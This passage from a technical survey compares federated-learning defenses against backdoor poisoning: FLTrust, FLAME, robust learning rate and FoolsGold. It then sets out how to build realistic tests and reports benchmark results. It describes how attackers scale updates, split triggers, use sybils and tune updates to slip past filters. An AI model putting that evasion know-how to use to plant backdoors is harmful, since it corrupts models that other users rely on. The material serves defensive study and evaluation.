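The plain average would be (1.38, 0.5, 1). FLTrust gives (0.91, 0, 0.18), which removes most of the backdoor but also removes all of the minority client's contribution. The minority client's update is at a right angle to the server's, so it gets no weight, regardless of its length or how much data it was trained on. The attacker keeps almost a quarter of the weight because its update mixes the backdoor with ordinary learning. Changing the mix wouldn't help the attacker much, because turning further towards the backdoor lowers its trust score. Its best angle here would be 49 degrees instead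 of 53, which would barely change the result.

If the root dataset included some data like the minority client's, the server's update might be (0.8, 0.6, 0). The minority client's trust score would then be 0.6, and the second coordinate of the result would be 0.22. An honest client's weight therefore depends on what the operator put in the root dataset. Near-right angles are also common in large models, because two random directions in a million-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. If no client has a positive cosine, the formula divides zero by zero, so an implementation needs a rule for such rounds.

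Cao and colleagues tested each part of FLTrust on an uneven split of MNIST, where the full method's test error without an attack was 5%. When they kept negative scores instead of setting them to zero, the error rose to 28%. When they skipped the rescaling, a scaled backdoor attack raised the error to 94%. A model trained on the root dataset alone had an error of 21%, so clients' updates still helped. They also tried including the server's own update in the average with a trust score of 1, but an attack designed for FLTrust then raised the error to 94%.

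Rescaling also lengthens short updates. Cao and colleagues justify this by saying that short updates are more likely to come from honest clients, and that lengthening them dilutes the malicious updates. With rescaling, a client whose data the model already fits well counts as much as one that is still learning a lot.

The FLTrust paper proves that, with any number of malicious clients, the trained model stays within a bounded distance of the best one. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss and one training step per client per round. It also assumes that every client's data and the root dataset come from the same distribution. The bound contains a factor of about $\sqrt{3.6\,d/|D_0|}$, where $d$ is the number of weights and $|D_0|$ is the size of the root dataset. For a million weights and 100 root examples, this factor is about 190, so the bound is probably too loose to be informative for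 neural networks. Like the earlier proofs, this one doesn't limit the attack success rate.

FLTrust's experimental claims were stronger. On six datasets, usually with 20% of clients malicious, the attack success rate was at most 3%, and test error under attack was at most 4 percentage points higher than with FedAvg and no attack. But the only backdoor attack in these experiments multiplied each malicious update by the number of clients, and FLTrust's rescaling cancels that multiplication. Cao and colleagues also designed an attack with full knowledge of FLTrust, but it aimed to raise the error rather than plant a backdoor. They didn't test a backdoor attack that keeps malicious updates close to the direction of the server's update.

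FLTrust assumes that honest updates point in broadly the same direction as the server's update. It doesn't need an estimate of the number of attackers, but the operator must choose the size and contents of the root dataset and keep it free of poisoned examples. A moderate imbalance in the root dataset did little harm in the experiments. When 40% of the root examples came from one digit on the uneven MNIST split, the error under attack stayed at or below 8%. When that share was 80%, the strongest attacks raised the error to about 90%.

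### FLAME

FLAME needs no trusted data. Nguyen and colleagues designed it on the view that no filter can catch every backdoored update, because an attacker can make its update as similar to honest ones as it likes. The filter therefore removes only updates that deviate strongly in direction, and clipping and noise are there to weaken whatever gets through. The server does the following in each round:

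1. It computes the cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine similarity, between every pair of clients.
2. It groups the clients with the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN and rejects all those outside the main cluster.
3. It finds the median length $S$ of all the updates, including the rejected ones, and shortens any accepted update that is longer.
4. It averages the accepted updates with equal weights.
5. It adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma=\lambda S$ to every weight.

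HDBSCAN finds dense groups without a preset number of clusters or maximum distance. It links the closest clients first and then more distant ones, so groups grow and merge. Nguyen and colleagues require a cluster to contain at least $n/2+1$ clients. Two separate groups can't both be that large, so the algorithm only has to choose between smaller and larger versions of one group. It picks the version with the most uniform density and labels all other clients outliers.

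Earlier methods split the updates into two clusters and discarded the smaller one. Without an attack, this could discard many honest clients' updates. It could also fail if attackers planted several backdoors at once, because some of the malicious updates might be clustered with the honest ones.

When honest updates vary, the server could accept the attacker's update and reject honest ones, as the seven-client example shows. In the variation where the honest clients' second coordinates run from −0.1 to 0.1, in the same order as their first coordinates, their updates point between 7.1 degrees below the first axis and 2.9 degrees above it. The attacker's update points 2.7 degrees above. The minimum cluster is four clients, and the four closest in direction are the attacker and the honest clients whose first coordinates are 1.1, 1.2 and 3.0. If the server accepts only these four, it shortens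 the three honest updates to the median length of 1.05 and leaves the attacker's unchanged. Before the server adds noise, the result is (1.05, 0.039).

This second coordinate is more than five times that of the plain average, because the server rejected the three honest clients with negative values and kept those with positive ones. The minority client passes the filter because only the length of its update is unusual, but clipping shrinks that update by about two thirds.

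The FLAME paper is inconsistent about what the server compares. The text refers to the angles between updates, but the formula and the algorithm use the clients' complete models. Suppose the shared model has length 10, and two clients send updates of length 1 that are at right angles to the shared model and to each other. The cosine distance between the updates is 1, but between the complete models it is only 0.01. If one client multiplies its update by ten, the distance between the updates stays at 1, but the distance between the models rises to 0.30. Nguyen and colleagues argue that scaling an update can't affect the cosine distance, which is true only if the server compares updates. If it compares complete models, the filter will detect scaled attacks more easily but will also be more likely to reject honest clients with long updates.

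The median clipping bound shrinks as updates do, and it stays within the range of honest lengths as long as most clients are honest. It is also strict, clipping nearly half of the updates in a round. By comparison, Sun and colleagues' bound of 3 clipped fewer than one in ten honest updates in most rounds. On traffic data from household devices, Nguyen and colleagues found that a fixed bound of 0.5 stopped the backdoor but reduced main-task accuracy to zero, while a bound of 10 let the backdoor through when at least 35% of a malicious client's data were poisoned.

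The amount of noise comes from a formula in differential privacy, a framework that limits how much a change in the training data can affect the result:

$$\lambda=\frac1\varepsilon\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give a stricter limit and require more noise. Nguyen and colleagues present as a proof the argument that FLAME's noise removes backdoors because a model that poisoned examples can't noticeably change has no backdoor. But differential privacy lets the probability of an outcome change by a factor of up to $e^\varepsilon$, and they set $\varepsilon$ to 395 for network traffic, 3,705 for images and 4,191 for word prediction. Even the smallest of these allows a factor with more than 170 digits, so the guarantee provides no meaningful protection at these settings. One supporting step, which links a backdoor's size and direction to the noise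 required, has a formal proof only for linear models.

The evidence for the noise is therefore experimental. In a test on the traffic data with 40 malicious clients out of 100, noise alone removed the backdoor only at $\sigma=0.10$, where main-task accuracy fell to 54%. With filtering and clipping added, $\sigma=0.01$ was enough to remove it, and main-task accuracy stayed at 100%. In another test, malicious clients poisoned between 5% and 20% of their data at random, so that their models filled the gap between honest and clearly poisoned ones. Backdoor accuracy reached 100% with the filter alone but stayed at 0% with the full method. Nguyen and colleagues also reported backdoor accuracy of 0% on three datasets against the stealthier variant of model replacement, and 4% against an edge-case attack.

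"FLAME: Taming Backdoors in Federated Learning" describes the method as making no assumption about how data are distributed, but the minimum cluster size implies one. More than half of the clients in each round must be honest, and their updates must form one dense group by direction. If the honest updates form two groups of similar size, the cluster must either span both or leave out many honest clients. With 100 clients, the filter can reject 49 even when all of them are honest.

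FLAME's operator has to choose $\lambda$, which the paper set to 0.001 for images and words and 0.01 for network traffic. The minimum cluster size and the use of the median are also choices, but the published method fixes both. Computing the distance between each pair of clients' updates takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 clients and about 500,000 for 1,000.

### The robust learning rate

Ozdayi and colleagues' own defense, the *robust learning rate* (RLR), doesn't reject or shorten any client's update. For each weight, the server counts how many clients want to increase it and how many want to decrease it. If the difference between these counts is below a threshold $\theta$, the server applies the average change in reverse:

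$$\eta_i=\begin{cases}\eta&\text{if }\left|\sum_k\operatorname{sgn}(\Delta_{k,i})\right|\ge\theta\\-\eta&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\eta_i$ is the learning rate for weight $i$, and $\operatorname{sgn}$ is +1 for an increase, −1 for a decrease and 0 for no change. The method assumes that attackers and honest clients want different changes to at least some weights, and that a few attackers can't produce a clear majority on those weights. Reversing the change moves the model away from the backdoor instead of just slowing its movement towards it.

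All seven clients' updates have the same sign on the first coordinate, which meets the threshold of $\theta=4$, so the server applies the plain average of 1.29. Only the attacker's update changes the second coordinate, so the server flips its contribution from 0.007 to −0.007. The minority client keeps its full influence because its update has the same sign as the others and RLR ignores the size of each client's update.

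This changes if the minority client's data affect a weight that the other clients' updates don't consistently raise or lower. Suppose the minority client's update raises that weight by 2, while three other updates raise it very slightly and three lower it very slightly. The average is an increase of about 0.29, but only one more update raises the weight than lowers it, so the server lowers the weight by about 0.29 instead. The model then moves away from what the minority client learned, which is worse for that client than having its update ignored.

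Such reversals may be frequent. In their test on handwriting from 3,383 users, Ozdayi and colleagues sampled 1% of clients per round, about 33, and set $\theta$ to 7. At least 20 of 33 clients must then agree on a weight's sign to prevent a reversal. If clients' signs on a weight were random, the server would reverse about 70% of such weights. The convergence proof assumes that every weight has less than a 25% chance of reversal, so it requires honest clients to agree on most weights.

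RLR's threshold must exceed the number of attackers in a round and can be at most the number of honest clients. Ozdayi and colleagues chose a value in this range by experiment. With a threshold of 4 on an even split of Fashion-MNIST, RLR reduced the backdoor's accuracy from 100% to 0%, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 93.4% to 92.9%. RLR also slowed training, so they suggest switching it on only when the model is close to convergence, though the operator must then choose when to switch. The server can combine RLR with clipping and noise, which would protect against attackers who send very large values.

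### FoolsGold

Unlike most rules, FoolsGold penalises updates that look alike. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, designed it against *sybils*, many clients under the control of one attacker. Sybils train towards the same backdoor, so their updates should resemble each other more than those of honest clients with different data. The server gives each client its own learning rate:

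1. It adds up each client's updates over all rounds so far, which averages out some of the randomness of training.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between every pair of these totals, looking mainly at the weights in the model's output layer that matter most for its predictions.
3. It notes each client's highest similarity to any other client. If an honest client happens to resemble a sybil that has an even closer match elsewhere, the server reduces the similarity it counts against the honest client. Fung and colleagues call this *pardoning*.
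4. It subtracts each client's highest remaining similarity from 1 and rescales the results so that the largest is 1. This gives a score $\alpha_i$.
5. It replaces $\alpha_i$ with $\kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}+0.5\right)$, limits the result to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the client's update by it.

The last step pushes most scores to 0 or 1. With $\kappa=1$, the value used in the experiments, a client with a score below 0.38 gets no weight and one with a score above 0.62 gets full weight. For example, two sybils with a similarity of 0.98 would normally get no weight, while honest clients whose highest similarity is 0.3 would get full weight. Adding more sybils doesn't help the attacker, and Fung and colleagues reported that FoolsGold withstood 990 sybils against 10 honest clients.

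FoolsGold relies on honest clients sending different updates, so unlike most defenses, it works better when data is uneven. In most of Fung and colleagues' experiments, each honest client held a single class, which fits this assumption as closely as possible. They also tested clients with evenly mixed data and still kept the attack success rate below 1%. They explained that random sampling during training makes honest updates differ even when the data don't. But when Ozdayi and colleagues split the data evenly, FoolsGold gave all clients the same or very similar learning rates, and backdoor accuracy reached 100%.

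Honest clients that resemble each other, such as two hospitals with similar patients, can also lose influence. The rescaling in the fourth step protects them if all clients are equally similar, but if some clients are more distinctive, the similar ones lose weight relative to them. A lone attacker escapes the penalty because it has no near-duplicate. Fung and colleagues recommend adding a rule such as Multi-Krum to catch it, although they also found that Multi-Krum performs poorly on uneven data.

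Sybils can also disguise themselves by having one add a random vector to its update while another subtracts the same vector, which makes the two updates look different but leaves their sum unchanged. In Fung and colleagues' tests, comparing only the most important weights defeated this tactic, because changes to those weights would also disturb the attack.

The operator must choose $\kappa$, which weights to compare and whether to keep a history. Keeping a history takes memory and requires the server to recognise returning clients, and it helps little if most phones take part only once or twice. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients.

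The five rules give very different results for the original seven clients, whose honest average is (1.33, 0). The table leaves out added noise, applies the cosine rules to updates, and assumes FoolsGold has no history.

| Rule | Main settings to choose | Result for the seven clients |
|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | $M$, $\sigma$ | (1.04, 0.007) with $M=1.2$ |
| FLTrust | Size and contents of the root dataset | (1.00, 0.007) if the server's update is (1, 0) |
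| FLAME | $\lambda$, minimum cluster size | (0.98, 0) |
| RLR | $\theta$ | (1.29, −0.007) with $\theta=4$ |
| FoolsGold | $\kappa$, weights to compare, use of history | (1.05, 0.05) |

FLAME rejects the attacker here because the six honest updates point in exactly the same direction. FoolsGold penalises those six for the same reason. The attacker's direction differs from theirs by less than three degrees, but that is enough to make the attacker the most distinctive client in the round. FoolsGold's rescaling then gives the attacker full weight and the honest clients none, so the server applies the attacker's update unchanged.

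## Setting up a test that resembles real clients

Small differences between honest clients can determine whether a rule keeps an attacker out, as FLAME's results in the seven-client example showed. A useful test therefore needs simulated clients that differ from one another as real clients do, and attackers that take part about as often as real ones could. Published tests vary widely in both respects and in what they measure.

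### Dividing the data among clients

Most testers divide an ordinary dataset among simulated clients with the Dirichlet distribution, which produces random shares that add up to 1. For each class, the tester draws one share per client and deals out the examples accordingly. With $K$ clients, each share averages $1/K$ and has a variance of

$$\frac1K\left(1-\frac1K\right)\frac{1}{K\alpha+1}$$

which increases as α gets smaller.

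Suppose clients A and B divide four classes of 1,000 pictures each. The draws are random, so the table uses four evenly spaced percentiles of the distribution (the 12.5th, 37.5th, 62.5th and 87.5th) as typical shares for client A, and client B gets the rest.

| α | A's pictures of class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 47 | 953 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 309 | 691 | 962 |
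| 100 | 459 | 489 | 511 | 541 |

At α = 0.1, each client holds nearly all of two classes and almost nothing of the other two. At α = 100, the split is close to even.

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures per class, so with 100 clients the average client gets 50 of each. At α = 0.1, a client has a 56% chance of getting no pictures of a given class. At α = 0.5 the chance is 11%, and at α = 100 it is negligible. The total number of pictures per client averages 500, with a standard deviation of about 470 at α = 0.1, 220 at α = 0.5 and 16 at α = 100. Lowering α therefore changes both the mix of classes and the amount of data, so the test can't show which of the two affected a defense. A tester can separate them by giving every client the same number of pictures and varying only the mix of classes.

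Dao and colleagues found values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in earlier work and used 0.5 themselves. Results at different values aren't directly comparable.

Another common method is the *class-probability split*. The tester divides the clients into groups, one for each class, and sends each example to its class's group with probability $q$ and to each other group with probability $(1-q)/(G-1)$, where $G$ is the number of groups. With ten classes, $q=0.1$ gives an even split, while $q=0.5$ puts half of each class in one group and about 5.6% in each of the others.

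*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared class-probability splits with Dirichlet splits. Class-probability splits gave clients almost equal amounts of data, and nearly every client had examples of every class. Clients in the same group also had very similar data. Dirichlet splits varied much more from client to client, as real datasets do. On Fashion-MNIST without an attack, trimmed mean reached 84% to 89% accuracy on both kinds of split. An untargeted attack reduced this to 75% on the most uneven class-probability split and to 59% on the most uneven Dirichlet split. The two scales of unevenness don't correspond exactly, so some of this gap may reflect how extreme each setting was.

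With 100 clients and ten groups, a class-probability split gives every honest client about nine others with similar data. If most clients take part in each round, there are no real minority clients, which makes the test easier for a rule that looks for a dense group of updates. *Buffer is All You Need* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that FLTrust and FLAME were tested only on this kind of uneven data in their original papers, and that none of the eight earlier defenses it reviewed had been tested on more than two kinds.

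Lyu and colleagues tested five kinds. Besides the two splits above, they used these:

- Each client has examples of only a few classes, by default two.
- All clients have the same mix of classes, but the tester adds random noise to their examples, by default with a standard deviation of 0.5. The noise has to differ between clients, or their data would still come from one distribution.
- Clients have different amounts of data. The tester draws the sizes from a Dirichlet distribution, by default with a parameter of 0.5.

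The kind of unevenness can matter as much as its degree. Lyu and colleagues tested FLAME against a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10 and measured an attack success rate of 3% with even data, 5% with a Dirichlet split and 19% when clients had different amounts of data.

Clients differ in their hardware and connections as well as their data. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated slow devices, which make fewer passes over their data, and poor connections, which prevent some updates from arriving. They cite a speed test in which an image model took 1.7 milliseconds on an iPhone 16 Pro and 3 milliseconds on a Samsung tablet. A client that makes fewer passes usually sends a smaller update, so a test in which every device is equally fast makes honest updates more alike than they would be in practice.

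Datasets that already belong to separate users avoid the need to invent a split. Dao and colleagues' benchmark includes three:

| Dataset | Task | Clients | Average examples per client | Clients sampled per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | Recognise handwritten characters | 3,550 writers | 227 | 30 |
| Reddit | Predict the next word | 83,293 authors | 247 | 100 |
| Sentiment140 | Classify tweets as positive or negative | 660,120 users | 2.4 | 50 |

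Using these datasets still involves choices. Dao and colleagues left out Reddit authors with fewer than 100 posts so that each client had enough data to train on, but this removed the clients with the least data. In Sentiment140, by contrast, a typical client has so few tweets that all of them may be positive or all negative. Versions of the same dataset also differ. Khan and colleagues describe FEMNIST as having 3,400 clients and used 300 of them.

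Simulated splits let a tester change how uneven the data is while keeping everything else the same, which isn't possible with a natural dataset. They are therefore better for finding how uneven the data must be before a defense starts to fail. Natural datasets help to check whether real users differ enough to cause that failure.

### How often attackers take part

In a *single-shot* attack, malicious clients take part in one round and scale up their updates. In a *multi-shot* attack, they take part repeatedly, usually without scaling. In some papers, all attackers take part in every round of the attack, or one takes part at fixed intervals. Dao and colleagues mainly let the server sample clients at random, and a malicious client attacks whenever the server picks it.

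In their CIFAR-10 setup, with 10 malicious clients among 100 and 10 sampled per round, the probability that $k$ of the sampled clients are malicious is

$$P(k)=\frac{\binom{10}{k}\binom{90}{10-k}}{\binom{100}{10}}$$

This gives 33% of rounds with no attacker, 41% with one and 26% with more than one. A test that forces exactly one attacker into every round has the same average number of malicious updates, but it doesn't measure how the defense affects honest clients when there is no attacker, or test whether two or three attackers together can get past the defense.

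Both the share of attackers and the number of clients sampled per round matter. If 10% of the FEMNIST writers are malicious and the server samples 30 writers each round, only about 4% of rounds have no attacker.

Random sampling is a serious obstacle for attacks that need several malicious clients in the same round. The original DBA experiments on images used four attackers among 100 clients. If the server samples ten clients at random, all four will appear together in only about one round in 18,700. Chen and colleagues make the same point about attacks that rely on at least four malicious clients per round. They calculate that 71 of the 100 clients would have to be malicious for a 99% chance of this. Their figure treats the ten picks as independent, but a server doesn't pick the same client twice in a round, so the exact number is 69, which is still unrealistically high.

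They also argue that attacks lasting five rounds in a row are almost impossible because the chance is only one in 100,000, but that is the chance of one particular client being picked every time. An attacker with ten clients needs only one of them to be picked in each round, which has about a 13% chance of happening over five given rounds. Random sampling therefore rules out close coordination between the attacker's clients, but the attacker can still influence the model for several rounds in a row.

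A short attack in which every attacker is forced to take part can make a backdoor look stronger but less durable than it would be in practice. In *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) ran the same attack with random and forced participation, using four malicious clients among 100. The server either sampled ten clients at random for 200 rounds or included all four attackers in each of 20 rounds, so both versions produced 80 malicious updates on average. On CIFAR-10 without a defense, forced participation gave a higher ASR at the end of the attack, 92% compared with 87%. After 100 more rounds without attackers, however, its ASR was 32%, compared with 53% for random participation. Forced participation also gave a weaker backdoor at that point in the other five combinations of dataset and model.

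Chen and colleagues consider it realistic for 1% to 10% of clients to be malicious, because taking over many devices is expensive. Khan and colleagues tested a much larger system, whose clients were 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow. An untargeted attack by 20% of them did serious damage, but that would require controlling more than 60,000 devices. When less than 2% of clients were malicious, the attack had no effect, even with plain averaging. This result is weak evidence about backdoors, which can need far fewer clients if the attackers scale up their updates, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues did.

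Chen and colleagues tested six backdoor attacks and found that the results were much less uniform under more realistic conditions. With even data and identical devices, several attacks had an ASR close to 100% on many datasets. With uneven data, slow devices and lost connections, several still worked well on CIFAR-10 and two text datasets. On the tabular dataset Texas100, the edge-case attack remained effective, but DBA, model replacement and Neurotoxin did not. A larger share of malicious clients didn't always produce a higher ASR. The experiments changed several conditions together, so they don't show which one weakened the attacks. The uneven split was also fairly mild, with α = 0.9.

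The timing of the attack matters too. Dao and colleagues train their CIFAR-10 model for 2,000 rounds without attackers or a defense, then for 300 rounds with the defense switched on, and only then start the attack. The 300-round warm-up is needed because a defense changes the shared model, which changes the updates that clients send. Without the warm-up, a tester could mistake these changes for effects of the attack. But by the time the defense is switched on, the model has already learned from all clients under FedAvg, so this procedure may not show whether the defense would have kept the model from learning a minority client's data. Training with the defense from the first round would show this.

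### What to measure

The ASR can change sharply from one round to the next, so its value in the final round is partly luck. Dao and colleagues average it over the last 30 rounds of a 300-round attack. Chen and colleagues average it over the last 10% of training and also report how much it varies. For the last $m$ of $T$ rounds, the two numbers are

$$\overline{\text{ASR}}=\frac1m\sum_{t=T-m+1}^{T}\text{ASR}_t\qquad\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{t=T-m+1}^{T}\bigl(\text{ASR}_t-\overline{\text{ASR}}\bigr)^2}$$

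If the ASR alternates between 0% and 100%, the average is 50% and $s$ is 50 points. If it stays at 50%, the average is the same but $s$ is zero. In the first case, measuring only the final round would give either 0% or 100%.

The highest ASR in any round is also worth reporting, because an operator might release the model from that round. In one of Dao and colleagues' tests of RLR, the ASR averaged 11% over the last 30 rounds but had reached 100% earlier. The tester should also measure the ASR before the attack starts, since an optimised trigger can work on a clean model.

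*Lifespan* is the number of rounds after the attack for which the ASR stays above a threshold, usually 50%. This cut-off can exaggerate small differences. Against plain averaging on CIFAR-10, Dao and colleagues measured an average ASR of 58% and a lifespan of 263 rounds for a fixed trigger. An edge-case attack had an average ASR of 47% and a lifespan of zero. Its backdoor might have faded just as slowly, but its ASR was already below the threshold. Lian and colleagues avoid this by reporting the ASR 25, 50 and 100 rounds after the attack.

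Main-task accuracy needs to be measured in a separate run without attackers, because otherwise damage done by the defense is hard to tell apart from damage done by the attack. Dao and colleagues train a model from scratch with each defense for this purpose. Overall accuracy can still hide poor accuracy on small classes. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the pictures from every CIFAR-10 class except one. Overall accuracy was 68%, close to the 71% they had measured with balanced data, because the large class raised the figure. The average of the ten classes' accuracies was only 52%. Accuracy for individual clients can reveal similar losses.

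For a defense that rejects updates, the tester should count both the honest updates it rejects and the malicious updates it accepts. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest updates rejected, which Dao and colleagues measure in rounds without attackers. This measurement can mislead for rules that take the number of updates to reject as an input. Dao and colleagues gave Multi-Krum the true number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server wouldn't know, so its FPR in attack-free rounds was bound to be zero.

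The acceptance rate, the share of malicious updates that get into the aggregate, helps to explain a low ASR. If the acceptance rate is also low, the filter is probably blocking the attack. If it is high, the backdoor is failing for another reason, such as honest training or a poorly designed attack, and a better attack might succeed. The acceptance rate is of little use for norm clipping, which accepts every update. For rules that shrink or reweight updates, the malicious clients' share of the total weight is more useful.

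### Faults in published tests

Khan and colleagues reviewed the experiments in 50 papers on defenses against poisoning in federated learning, and found six common weaknesses:

| Practice | Share of papers | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only on MNIST | About 30% | Attacks do little damage on such an easy task, even with a weak defense |
| Using evenly split data | About 50% | Malicious updates stand out more |
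| Training with FedSGD, in which each client sends a single gradient per round | About 40% | Training takes longer, which gives attackers more time |
| Using simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels | About 40% | Even a weak defense may stop them |
| Not testing with a large population of which few clients take part each round | 76% | The defense may not work, or may cost too much, at that scale |
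| Not reporting results for individual clients | 96% | Averages hide clients that the model serves badly |

Khan and colleagues then tested three defenses again, using only untargeted attacks, so the results are more useful for designing tests than for judging protection against backdoors. With 20% of clients malicious, trimmed mean lost very little accuracy on MNIST but up to 50% on CIFAR-10. The training algorithm also made a large difference. An earlier study had used FedSGD for 2,000 rounds on MNIST, and the attack had reduced accuracy from 96% to 81%. With FedAvg, Khan and colleagues reached 98% in 50 rounds, and the same attack reduced it only to 96%.

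The second defense, FLDetector, predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and removes clients whose updates don't match. It identified every malicious client on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but none on FEMNIST, where honest updates differ more. Khan and colleagues then designed an attack that kept malicious updates close to FLDetector's predictions. In one MNIST test, FLDetector removed 45% of the honest clients and none of the malicious ones.

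FedRecover, the third defense, is designed to repair a model after an attack by estimating what the honest clients would have sent. It worked well on the simpler datasets but fell 11 points short of the original accuracy on FEMNIST and 19 points short on CIFAR-10. In one comparison, retraining from scratch with honest clients reached about 80% accuracy, while FedRecover reached about 76% with the same amount of communication.

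Errors in the code can distort results too. Dao and colleagues found that most of the published attack code they examined added the trigger after preprocessing steps such as normalisation, which rescales the pixel values. A real attacker can change only the picture itself, so the trigger must be added before preprocessing. The official code for A3FL also let poisoned inputs range from −2 to 2, although Dao and colleagues say valid inputs run from 0 to 1. Correcting this made the attack much weaker, but it still had an ASR of 97% against plain averaging in their benchmark.

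Dao and colleagues found a mistake in the code for another attack, 3DFed. The code miscalculated distances in DeepSight, a defense that groups similar models to find malicious ones, which made DeepSight much worse at detecting the attack. They acknowledge that their own code may also contain errors.

A comparison can be unfair even when the code is correct. Xie and colleagues compared DBA, which used four attackers, with a single client using the whole trigger, so the comparison couldn't show whether splitting the trigger made any difference. Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of distributed backdoors and found none that compared a split trigger with a whole trigger used by the same attackers.

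They ran this comparison themselves. On CIFAR-10 with random participation and no defense, they measured the following ASRs:

| Attackers and trigger | At the end of the attack | 100 rounds later |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker, whole trigger | 52% | 17% |
| Four attackers, whole trigger | 87% | 53% |
| Four attackers, one piece each | 86% | 44% |

Almost all of DBA's advantage came from the extra attackers. In every setting where Lian and colleagues measured their effect, adding attackers raised the average ASR by 7.5 to 83.4 points. Splitting the trigger changed it by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions were tuned equally. They also repeated DBA's original schedule, in which each attacker sends one scaled update, and found that a single attacker who sent four such updates came within 6.1 points of four attackers with the whole trigger.

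Splitting the trigger can still help the attacker. DBA's original trigger puts the four pieces close together. When Lian and colleagues moved them to the corners of the picture, the split trigger's ASR on CIFAR-10 100 rounds after the attack was 17 points higher than the whole trigger's. In models trained on pieces, the best single piece on its own typically achieved 86% of the whole trigger's ASR, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. A defense might therefore suppress the whole trigger but leave a working piece. Lian and colleagues checked 15 papers that used DBA as a test. None had looked for this, and eight didn't say whether the server sampled the attackers or a schedule forced them in.

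Lian and colleagues tested only small patterns on images, with five repetitions per setting. Their work also shows how easily tuning can bias a comparison. They first chose the attackers' training time using the whole trigger, and the split trigger then appeared up to 56 points worse on small networks. When the attackers trained longer with both triggers, the split trigger did at least as well as the whole one on average.

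### A test specification

The following test uses 100 simulated clients and mostly follows Dao and colleagues' schedule. Testers who know the real number of clients or how many take part in each round should use those numbers instead.

1. Divide the same dataset with Dirichlet α at 100, 0.5 and 0.1, and keep everything else fixed. Repeat the test on a dataset with real users, such as FEMNIST. If the real clients differ in how much data they have or how good it is, simulate this in separate runs.
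2. Choose the defense's settings on a trial run and leave that run out of the results. Don't give the defense the true number of attackers in each round.
3. Train the model to convergence without attackers, then run 300 rounds with the defense. Separately, train a model from scratch with the defense and no attackers to measure main-task accuracy overall and for each class.
4. Make 10 of the 100 clients malicious and give each its own data. Sample 10 clients at random in each round, attack for 300 rounds, and continue for another 300 without attackers. Repeat this with one malicious client, and then with a single-shot attack that scales its updates.
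5. Use a fixed trigger, an edge-case attack, an optimised trigger and an attack designed to get past this particular defense. Add artificial triggers before any preprocessing, and measure the ASR on examples that the attacker didn't train on.
6. Run FedAvg with the same clients, attackers and random seeds. If an attack splits its trigger, also run the same attackers with the whole trigger, and test each piece separately.
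7. Report the ASR before the attack, its average and variation over the last 30 attack rounds, its highest value, and its value 25, 50 and 100 rounds after the attack. Also report the number of attackers in each round, the acceptance rate or share of weight for malicious updates, and the FPR in rounds without attackers.
8. Repeat every comparison with at least six random seeds and report each result. If one defense does better in all five of five runs, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.063, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Six out of six gives 0.031.

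## What the published comparisons found

Two benchmarks, FLPoison and BackFed, and one controlled study of split triggers have compared many of these rules. The results are consistent on norm clipping, which stops attackers who scale up their updates but does little against others. They conflict most on FLAME and Krum. On CIFAR-10 with uneven data, the attack success rate against FLAME averaged 20% in FLPoison. In BackFed, it was 84% with a fixed trigger, higher than with no defense.

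### FLPoison

Zhang and colleagues tested 15 attacks against 17 defenses on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They ran each pairing with two training algorithms and two data splits, one even and one Dirichlet with α = 0.5, for a total of 2,040 settings. Every client took part in every round, so the number of attackers stayed constant during a run.

Eight of the attacks are untargeted. The other seven try to make the model give a particular wrong answer: a fixed trigger, DBA, model replacement, an edge-case attack, Neurotoxin, AlterMin and label flipping. AlterMin alternates between training the backdoor and making the update look normal. In label flipping, malicious clients relabel examples without adding a trigger, so it isn't strictly a backdoor attack.

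Zhang and colleagues used two training algorithms, FedSGD and FedOpt. FedSGD uses a single gradient per client. With FedOpt, each client trains for five local epochs, and the chosen settings make it equivalent to FedAvg with equal weights.

The table shows the FedAvg results in percent, averaged over the seven targeted attacks. Each cell lists the result for even data first, then uneven data. Accuracy means main-task accuracy during the attacks.

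| Rule | MNIST, ASR | MNIST, accuracy | CIFAR-10, ASR | CIFAR-10, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 90.9 → 75.7 | 85.0 → 83.6 | 41.6 → 55.8 | 66.5 → 69.5 |
| Krum | 20.0 → 45.8 | 96.8 → 86.7 | 7.9 → 10.5 | 75.0 → 55.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 19.0 → 54.6 | 98.1 → 94.8 | 8.3 → 8.2 | 74.4 → 71.9 |
| Bulyan | 19.9 → 58.7 | 97.6 → 78.4 | 8.8 → 13.4 | 73.4 → 69.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.7 → 60.7 | 84.9 → 83.1 | 54.0 → 61.7 | 76.2 → 75.9 |
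| Median | 59.4 → 49.7 | 98.1 → 92.1 | 51.6 → 59.2 | 76.1 → 74.3 |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 85.6 → 64.5 | 97.9 → 92.5 | 53.4 → 57.6 | 76.2 → 75.0 |
| Norm clipping | 91.0 → 68.3 | 85.3 → 90.3 | 53.2 → 58.3 | 67.4 → 70.1 |
| FLTrust | 21.0 → 13.8 | 97.9 → 91.9 | 45.7 → 45.1 | 72.5 → 71.5 |
| FLAME | 6.3 → 40.3 | 98.8 → 96.8 | 21.4 → 20.3 | 76.0 → 68.9 |
| FoolsGold | 76.0 → 35.5 | 42.6 → 24.8 | Failed to run | Failed to run |

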